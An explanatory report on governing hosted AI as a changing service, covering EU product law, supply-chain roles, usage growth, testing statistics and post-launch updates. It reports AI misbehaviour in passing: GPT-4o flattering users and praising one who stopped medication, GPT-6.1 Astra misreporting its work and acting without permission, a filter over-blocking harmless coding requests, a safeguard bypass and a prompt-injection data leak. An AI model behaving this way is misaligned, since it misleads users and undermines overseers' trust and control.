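# Governing AI as a changing service: growth in use, updates after launch and third-party responsibility

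## What changes when AI is a service and not a finished product

Most commercial AI now reaches people as a hosted service. The model, a trained network with numerical weights, stays on servers and answers requests that customers send over the internet. Whoever runs the servers can change the system at any time, and other companies build their own products on it. Governments and companies took much of their approach to AI safety from the regulation of ordinary goods, where a maker finishes an object, has it checked and sells it. Lawyers, auditors and computer scientists now disagree about how much of that approach still applies when the product keeps changing and several companies share control of it.

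### How product safety works

The European Union's AI Act takes its structure from the EU's rules for goods. Before selling a toy or a pressure vessel, the manufacturer must analyse its risks and show that it meets the rules, a procedure called conformity assessment. According to the EU's guidance for businesses, *Conformity assessment*, manufacturers may assess some products themselves but must have others checked by a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated for this purpose. Either way, the manufacturer stays responsible, even if it subcontracts the design or production.

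The European Commission's guide to these rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022) explains when they apply. Each unit enters the market once and must meet the rules in force at that time. It stops counting as a new product when it reaches its end user, though authorities can still order a recall. Whoever sells the finished product is responsible for all of it, including parts bought from others. If someone later changes its performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and this alters the hazard or raises the risk, that person becomes the manufacturer of a new product when they supply it again and must meet the rules again.

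Product regulation also covers what happens after sale. A 2008 reform put as much weight on policing goods already on sale as on the requirements before sale, and the guide applies its test for modified products to software updates too. The difficulty is with products that keep changing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a mismatch between a product life made up of separate events and AI agents, which act with some independence and adapt continuously, and ranks it as the deepest tension in the present framework. At the other extreme, developers freeze aircraft software after certification, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, so the evidence still describes the software that flies.

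### Four assumptions

A launch-time assessment, meaning safety testing and review done once before release, is informative about later use only if four things hold:

- People use the same object that the assessor tested.
- The assessor knows what people will use it for.
- One party controls the object and can correct it.
- The object spreads slowly enough for someone to notice faults before most users have them.

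All four hold fairly well for a dishwasher, the example the legal scholar Lilian Edwards (2022) used in *Expert opinion*, a critique of the draft AI Act for the Ada Lovelace Institute. A dishwasher's manufacturer knows best how to make it safe, so it makes sense to place the duties on the manufacturer at the start. With AI, she argued, how later companies adapt and use a system may matter as much as how the first company built it.

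*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) gives a rough way to think about what a false assumption costs. For a model f, let R_B(f) be its performance on a benchmark, a standard test, and R_D(f) its performance in real use. Then

R_D(f) − R_B(f) ≈ Σ Γ_a

where Γ_a is the part of the gap that comes from assumption a. If every assumption holds, the terms are close to zero and the test result carries over. The paper offers this as a heuristic for deciding which assumptions to check first. It cannot be an exact accounting, because the size of each term depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions, and two that fail together can do more damage than the same two failing apart.

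### Copies and hosted models

An installed copy of a program works the same way until it is updated, and the buyer can often refuse the update. The developer of a hosted model gives customers no copy and keeps control of the weights, its own standing instructions to the model, the safety filters, the default settings and the usage records. It also decides which model answers each request, which customers have access and when to shut the model down. If a separate company hosts the model, that company holds some of these controls.

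On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how long audits of hosted models stay valid, classes this as a change of filter with unchanged weights. A customer who tested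 Fable 5 for debugging on 10 June therefore had a somewhat different service on 2 July, under the same name and with the same underlying model.

Customers do not always get notice of a change. In the same month, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had secretly restricted the model's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of sabotage. Written instructions can also change a model's behaviour. In August, the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from Anthropic's instructions to Claude that recounts the June suspension so that the model can answer questions about events after its training data ends.

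This control is valuable for safety. A provider can withdraw an AI service or add a safeguard for every user within a day, which a dishwasher maker cannot do with machines it has already sold.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, are much closer to finished products. Once a company has downloaded one, the developer cannot alter, withdraw or monitor that copy. An audit of the copy still applies as long as the company leaves it unchanged, so Facchini exempts models that an organisation runs on its own machines. However, a fault discovered later stays in every copy whose owner does nothing about it. The difference depends on who runs the model, because a company can also rent an open-weight model from a host and become a service customer again. Facchini used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 through a host, Together AI, which removed it from its pay-per-request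 service in May 2026.

### One request through four companies

Suppose developer A trains a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. Host C runs the model on its servers and sells access. Firm B builds a CV-screening tool on the model, and employer D uses the tool to fill a bookkeeping job. These four parties match roles in the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security: model provider (A), model serving (C), application developer (B) and system user (D). The job applicant has the most to lose but holds none of these roles.

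A recruiter at D uploads a CV through B's web page, the user interface. B's software extracts the text and fetches D's job description and scoring guide from a database, a step called retrieval. It adds B's standing instructions at the start, perhaps to score the CV from one to ten and give reasons. It then sends all of this to C through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. C checks B's account. A filter checks the request for forbidden content, and a router selects the server, and sometimes the model, that will handle it.

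This is the first step that uses the model's weights. The model processes the bundle and generates an answer piece by piece. It may first call a tool, such as a search of a public register of accountants. B's software then runs the search and sends the result back to the model for another pass. The finished answer goes through a second filter. B's software then extracts the score, compares it with a cut-off and places the applicant in a ranked list, and the recruiter reads the top of the list.

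In its guidance for business customers, Microsoft groups these steps into platform, application and usage layers, and notes that security duties generally fall on whoever performs the task. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under one of its recitals, in the collection *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. If B raises the cut-off from six to seven, or D rewrites the job description, different people get interviews, and no test of A's weights could have detected the change.

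### Where the assumptions fail

If B tested its tool in January and A replaced the model in March, B's report now describes a version that no employer uses. This matters legally because New York City has required independent bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, and an audit serves as evidence for up to a year. Facchini ran the closest real test of whether such evidence lasts that long. In September 2025, four language models decided how much to invest in a start-up, with only the founder's name and university varying. A year later, two of the models had been retired and the host had withdrawn a third. The fourth was still available under the same dated name, but its pattern of bias had changed. It had given founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, and now gave them €12,966 more. The prompts were identical to the byte, so their wording cannot explain the change.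 The cause is unknown, partly because the 2025 records do not show which model produced the answers. Facchini also found no promise of a stable model, or of notice before a change, in the public terms of six companies, though private contracts may offer more.

A also had no particular reason to test for bookkeepers. Edwards concluded that nobody can assess the risk of a face-recognition system in the abstract, because its developer could sell it for controlling entry to prisons or for targeting advertisements to shoppers. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) observed that when customers can sign up and start without talking to anyone, the supplier has fewer chances to learn what they are doing or to step in, even though their requests pass through its machines. Uses also change after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists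 changing data and users who adapt to a system's output among the reasons why testing before deployment falls short. For example, applicants who work out what B's tool rewards will write their CVs to suit it.

The product analogy seems weakest on control. Suppose D notices that the tool ranks women lower than men with similar records. D can stop using the tool, but D cannot read B's instructions or alter A's weights, and as Edwards observed, a customer at the end of such a chain is very unlikely to have a contractual right to demand changes upstream. B is not much better placed. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from standing instructions, notes that each organisation in a chain can add its own instructions. None of them can then tell whether a bias comes from its own instructions, someone else's or the combination. Researchers call this limited visibility the accountability horizon.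 As *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises the idea, a company sees little of the chain beyond the firms it has contracts with.

CoSAI splits the system into components and gives each exactly one accountable party. Its worked example is an attack in which malicious text makes a chatbot leak customers' personal data. The model's developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such text, the platform for keeping its customers separate, the application builder for checking inputs and limiting access to data, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. This scheme is sensible when a harm can be traced to a component, but some harms cannot. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that risk can arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and stay hidden until someone puts the system to use. Suppose B set its cut-off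 at six because A's old model scored applicants generously, and A's new model scores them more harshly. Good applicants now fall below the cut-off, even though each component on its own works as its maker intended. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cautions that naming one company as owner of the deployed system does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that real value chains are far more complex and changeable than the roles set out in the AI Act.

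An update to a service can also reach every customer at once, whereas goods leave a factory in batches and the first buyers to have trouble give some warning to the rest. If C switches all its customers to a new version of its model, every employer using B's tool gets it the same day, as does every employer using a rival tool built on that model. Use of these services is also growing quickly. Faults in screening are slow to surface because rejected applicants seldom see their scores and employers never meet the people they did not interview. Comparing suppliers may not expose the problem either. In Facchini's investment task, models from all five developers favoured elite universities in all sixteen runs. If hiring tools behave the same way, an employer could see two of them agree and mistake a shared bias for accuracy.

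### Two meanings of "third party"

Writers on AI governance use "third party" for two different groups, one of which is other companies in the supply chain. Which companies count as third parties depends on which company you start from. For A, they are B, C and D. Article 25 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 25*) starts from the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, and the third party is any company that supplies it with a model, tools or components. If B's tool is high-risk, A is therefore the third party.

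The other group (notified bodies, auditors and government testers) assesses AI from outside. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, uses "third-party audits" in this sense in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). NTIA held that some models should not be used until they have been independently evaluated, and that no evaluation before deployment can find every risk.

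One company can belong to both groups. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, and its researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that the government learned about before the June suspension.

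## How fast AI use is growing and what scale does to risk

The common claim that AI use is growing exponentially fits traffic to hosted models well, according to figures companies have published over the past year. It fits the numbers of people and firms using AI less well, partly because the total number of people and firms is limited.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at a fixed rate of compound interest. If it gains the same amount each time, its growth is linear. The usual way to express exponential growth is as a doubling time:

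doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth factor is the later figure divided by the earlier one. Something that triples in a year has a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or about 7.6 months. Any two figures yield a doubling time, even if growth was not exponential, so checking whether it was exponential takes at least three.

### Traffic

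Companies that host models usually measure traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and generates. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives five quarters of figures from Alphabet, Google's parent company, on API traffic to Google's own models and monthly users of its chatbot app, Gemini. The third and fourth columns below are calculated from the second.

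| Quarter | Tokens per minute | Added since last quarter | Growth factor | Gemini app monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7bn | – | – | 650m |
| Q4 2025 | over 10bn | 3bn | 1.43 | over 750m |
| Q1 2026 | over 16bn | 6bn | 1.60 | not stated |
| Q2 2026 | about 22bn | 6bn | 1.38 | 950m |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32bn | 10bn | 1.45 | over 1bn |

The quarterly additions to traffic rose over the year, while the growth factor stayed at roughly 1.4 to 1.6. If traffic had kept gaining 3 billion tokens a minute each quarter, it would have reached only 19 billion by the end of the year. Over the year it grew by a factor of about 4.6, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.52, or 5.5 months. In the last two quarters, traffic doubled from 16 to 32 billion, a doubling time of six months. Alphabet put the latest quarterly rise at 40%, a little below the table's figure, presumably because of rounding.

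OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, grew even faster for a while. At its developer conference in October 2025, it reported processing 6 billion API tokens a minute (OpenAI, 2025). By 31 March 2026 it reported more than 15 billion (OpenAI, 2026), which implies a doubling time of about four and a half months. Figures from a second company are useful because one company can grow by taking customers from another. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that Gemini's share of US chatbot prompts rose from 17% to 30% in the first half of 2026 while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%, though Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error.

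"Exponential" is a fair description of API traffic over the past year but a poor basis for a long forecast. At the same pace, Google's traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in five years, to nearly 8,000 tokens a minute for every person alive. Software could use that many tokens without anyone reading them, but the supply of chips and electricity would have to keep up. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company was still "supply constrained". Its traffic figures therefore show how much it could serve, and demand may have been higher.

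### People and firms

User numbers grow much more slowly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports "our collective 1.2B weekly users" on 29 September 2026, against over 800 million for ChatGPT a year earlier. That is growth by a factor of 1.5, or a doubling time of about 20 months. The "collective" figure may include users of products other than ChatGPT, in which case ChatGPT's own growth was slower. Gemini's monthly users grew by a factor of 1.54 over a similar year, a doubling time of 19 months.

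Growth within those years was also uneven. According to dig.watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025. It gained about 300 million in the next six months and about 100 million in the six after that, and the latest total implies a gain of about 300 million more. Gemini added about 50 million users in its latest quarter, half what it added three quarters earlier. User growth has to level off eventually, because a user base of 1.2 billion that doubled every 20 months would exceed the world's population within five years.

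Use per person is rising, at least in the Gemini app. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reported that queries had tripled in one quarter. Monthly users rose from 450 million to 650 million in that time, so queries per user roughly doubled. Pichai reported that daily users then tripled in the year to July 2026. Monthly users only about doubled over the same year. Google's traffic also grew three times as much as Gemini's user base, but this is weaker evidence because the two figures cover different groups. API traffic comes from companies that build on Google's models, and most Gemini users never use the API.

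The best official figures on firms' AI use come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of firms said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the measured share jumped to about 18%. Because the question had changed, that jump is not evidence of growth. Under the new wording, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17% and 20% from December to May. The consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* uses the same survey and shows the share rising from 17.3% of firms in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, a rate that would double it in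 about 21 months. In health care and social assistance, where errors can be serious, the share rose faster, from 18.1% to 27.6%.

Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six latest surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but that these firms had 32% of employees. Willison also recalls a September 2025 chart that seemed to show large companies turning away from AI, which looks like a blip a year later. Future results will be harder to compare with earlier ones because, since 19 October 2026, the survey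 has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", following an executive order.

Other surveys report very different levels of use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Yet the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that the share of US workers using generative AI at work rose from 33% to 41% between August 2024 and November 2025, while the share of adults using it outside work rose from 36% to 50%. At those rates, use at work would double in about four years and use outside work in about two and a half.

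Firms' plans have been a fairly good guide to AI adoption over the next few months. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption by the end of June matched this. In the surveys up to May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, slightly below October's actual rate.

### What the figures leave out

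Token totals don't show how many tasks a model has completed. A short question may take a few hundred tokens, while an agent working through a pile of documents may take millions and produce one result. If traffic doubles because agents do longer jobs, the number of decisions that affect people may barely change. That number may also rise faster than traffic if builders find ways to do the same job with fewer tokens. Neither Google nor OpenAI gives a count of completed tasks alongside these totals, so a regulator cannot use them to work out how many loan applications or CVs a model has judged.

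Whose use a total includes also matters. In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described Google's figure as "direct API use by our customers", wording he had also used in the *Q4 earnings call*. This should exclude Google's own products. OpenAI referred only to "our APIs", which could include traffic from its own products. The difference can be large. In October 2025, Alphabet's count across all its products, including Search, was over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 30 billion a minute. That was more than four times the customer traffic at the time.

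Heavy use is concentrated too. In April, Pichai reported 330 cloud customers that had each processed more than a trillion tokens over the previous year, and in July he reported nearly 500. Such a customer may be a software firm with millions of users or a company running an internal process that few outsiders see, and the same traffic would create very different risks in each case.

### What a clean test can rule out

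Suppose testers run a system 10,000 times before launch and find no failure. Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. A service that answers a billion requests could still fail 300,000 times and be consistent with that result. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show it. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

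Even the 3-in-10,000 figure is optimistic for most real testing, because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will do. A set of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, may give little more information than 100 independent tests, which would raise the bound to about 3%. Testers who deliberately look for failures are useful because they find more of them in fewer attempts, but their results do not give a failure rate for ordinary use.

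The same tests give less assurance as use grows. If use rises 4.6-fold in a year, so does the number of failures that the original 10,000 tests leave possible. To keep that number constant, the developer would need about 46,000 clean tests in total after one year and more than 200,000 after two. These totals assume the system stays the same, because earlier results may be of little use in assessing a new model.

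### One fault, every customer

How much harm a fault does also depends on how long it stays in service:

failures before rollback = failure rate × uses per hour × hours until rollback

Suppose, for illustration, that an average request to Google's models takes 10,000 tokens. At 32 billion tokens a minute, the models would handle 192 million requests an hour. A fault that affects one request in a million would cause 192 failures an hour, or 1,920 over ten hours. At the previous year's traffic, the same fault would have caused 420 failures over ten hours.

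The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how the failures cluster. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance in any year that its record-keeping software breaks down. If they run separate systems that fail independently, about ten have a breakdown each year, and more than 25 almost never do. If they all depend on one hosted system, all 1,000 break down together in one year out of 100, and none do in the other 99. Engineers call this correlated failure. The average is ten a year in both cases. But when ten hospitals have trouble, their neighbours can take patients and the supplier can send people to help, and neither works when all 1,000 fail at once.

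The largest example so far involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then the update had disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. They included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was far greater than that percentage suggests.

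CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, explains how the fault got past its checks. The update contained a new type of attack-detection rule with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied values for only 20. Earlier rules of this type had passed testing and run without trouble for months because they accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July update was the first to require a specific value there. Customers who had chosen to stay on an older version of the program were not protected, because that choice did not apply to these rule updates. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages and to give customers more control over them. Sending an update to 1% of customers first cuts the uses per hour in the formula by about 99% while the company watches for trouble.

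Hosted AI has similar conditions because many products share a model. Pichai said in July that more than 9 million developers build with Google's models each month and that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, use its business AI platform.

A faulty AI update can be easier to reverse than CrowdStrike's was, because a model developer can restore the old version on its own servers. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its update did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. But a model developer cannot undo what the faulty version has already led people or software to do, such as sending a payment or rejecting an applicant.

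### Faster discovery

Scale also makes faults easier to find. Ten thousand tests have about a 1% chance of revealing a fault that affects one use in a million. At 192 million requests an hour, the same fault appears about three times a minute. Someone may notice it on the first day, and the developer can then correct it for everyone at once.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose users report one failure in 100 and the developer recognises a problem after 20 reports. About 2,000 failures then happen before anyone acts, whatever the size of the service. The service reaches that point in about 10 hours at this year's traffic, compared with 48 hours at last year's. Only the failures during the repair increase with scale. If rollback takes another three hours, 576 more failures happen in that time at this year's traffic and 126 at last year's, for totals of 2,576 and 2,126. On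 these assumptions, more than four times the traffic produces only about a fifth more harm, so the common worry that harm grows in step with use is wrong.

The result depends heavily on people noticing failures and reporting them to someone who can connect the reports. A CV score that is two points too low is harder to notice than a crashed computer. If users report only one failure in 100,000, it takes 2 million failures to produce 20 reports, and at 192 failures an hour the fault stays in service for more than a year. Legal duties to report incidents can help only with failures that somebody has noticed.

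## How AI systems are changed after launch

A company that hosts an AI system can change it in at least seven ways, only two of which alter the model's weights. The others are usually quicker. Some of the worst failures since 2025 began with a few lines of text or a routine change to server software, while the model stayed the same.

### What a company can change

Developers build a large model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text takes months and gives the model most of its abilities. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, and costs little enough that developers repeat it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training process for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a set of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning, it then writes its own answers, which are scored using rules called reward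 signals, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in the model's first year.

Further training can change a model's behaviour well beyond what the developer meant to change. In late 2025 ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to the reward signal for "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. OpenAI meant the signal to encourage a playful style, but in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal also favoured answers containing those words. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality, and many ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model had started training before OpenAI found the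 cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

Mentions of goblins are harmless, and the word is rare enough for people to notice. A slight loss of caution would be harder to spot. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that keep revising themselves from experience, cites earlier evidence that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety.

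Compression changes a model's weights without teaching it anything new. One method is to store each weight less precisely. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 50 at 4 bits, so the compressed version needs fewer chips. The conversion can take hours, while training takes weeks. Most rounding errors are tiny, and average test scores may hardly change. But when two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ.

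The system prompt, a system's standing instructions, is the easiest part to change because it is ordinary prose that an employee can rewrite in minutes. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions Drew Breunig's review of the 17,000-word prompt for Anthropic's Claude. Breunig found many "hotfixes", short passages that patch problems found after release. Anthropic used one to tell Claude that Donald Trump was president, which Claude could not have learned from training data that ended in October 2024. Each new line applies to every conversation and can affect how the model follows the existing lines.

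A filter typically scores how likely a text is to be harmful and blocks anything above a threshold. Staff can change the threshold in moments, but a stricter filter also blocks more innocent requests, as users of Fable 5 found in July 2026. Because attacks are rare, a filter can block far more innocent requests than attacks. For example, if one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests will include about 100 attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of other requests would then block about 99 attacks and 10,000 innocent requests.

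Companies can change routing rules just as quickly. A company may start sending easy questions to a cheaper model or, as with Fable 5, send blocked requests to an older one. Two people who choose the same product may then get answers from different models.

Tools and data sources change what information the model has when it answers. Connecting a new one takes some engineering, but after that the system's behaviour can change whenever the data does, without any action by the company. Models also commonly use tools in unexpected ways. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, responded to some questions about its opinions by searching for Musk's posts on the subject (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). xAI kept the search tool and rewrote the model's instructions.

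The same model weights can run on different chips and software. Engineers frequently change these to make a service faster or cheaper, and they intend users to notice no difference except the speed.

### From training to rollback

OpenAI's 2025 account also describes how an update to ChatGPT reaches users:

1. Staff test many small adjustments to training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single candidate model.
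2. The candidate goes through offline tests, which are fixed sets of problems on subjects such as maths and coding, along with checks of its personality and usefulness.
3. Experienced staff spend time talking to it. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
4. Safety tests, which can block the launch, look mostly at harm by malicious users and at answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. If the model may be among the most capable yet, staff also test whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company try to break its safeguards.
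5. A small number of users get the candidate in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and usage with those of people on the old version.
6. OpenAI moves everyone else over, watches for trouble and returns to the old version if necessary.

Small declines are hard to detect at any of these steps. Suppose a model answers a share p₁ of test questions correctly before an update and p₂ after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company must put this many questions to each version:

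n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 test questions, and detecting a fall from 80% to 79% takes more than 25,000. Testing both versions on the same questions reduces these numbers, often by a lot. But a company that tests an update on a few hundred questions will still miss many small declines, and these can add up over a year of updates.

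How long a rollback takes depends on what has changed. A company can restore old instructions almost at once, but restoring an old model can take longer because it needs enough servers to handle all the traffic. Some effects outlast the rollback. For example, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, still mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

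### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual journey, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you", according to a CNN report cited by the non-profit The Future Society in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*.

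The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for its models, discourages it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these few people's impressions against the good test results. It chose to launch the update and later called this "the wrong call".

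The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked. If training on user approval pushes a model towards flattery, users in a trial will tend to approve of the flattering model too. OpenAI overrode its expert testers, who were the only check in the process without this bias.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he found it worrying that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

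OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results look good. It also began adding tests for flattery to its release process, planned an early trial for volunteers and committed to announcing small updates and their known limitations.

Some evidence suggests that the first promise held. In 2025 OpenAI used its tests for deception mainly to track progress and seldom to stop a release, but in September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still had other new products to sell, having launched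 GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Because GPT-6.1 Astra was a major release, its cancellation is weaker evidence of how carefully OpenAI checks its many small ones.

### Serving faults at Anthropic

From August to early September 2025, some Claude users got worse answers because of three faults in how Anthropic ran its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

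On 5 August some requests to Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers greatly increased the number, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had trouble repeatedly while others had none. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

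The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

An attempted repair exposed a third fault. To write each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software chooses among the most likely. In December 2024, engineers found that this software sometimes dropped the most likely token because different steps rounded numbers differently, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the third fault. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results. The same request could work once and fail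 the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. The fault affected the model Haiku 3.5 and possibly others.

Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

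Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company also admitted relying too much on noisy tests. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right and every misrouted request produces a wrong answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, accuracy falls by only 0.64 percentage points, and by the formula above, detecting that takes about 62,000 questions per version. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it takes about 180 questions. The test questions would also have to pass through the same routing as customers' requests, since a test sent straight to a healthy server would not reveal the fault. Anthropic promised to run tests continuously on its live systems, and it replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation.

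Similar trouble returned in 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, because long pauses could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March engineers began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. They meant to do it once per session, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
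- On 16 April the company added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

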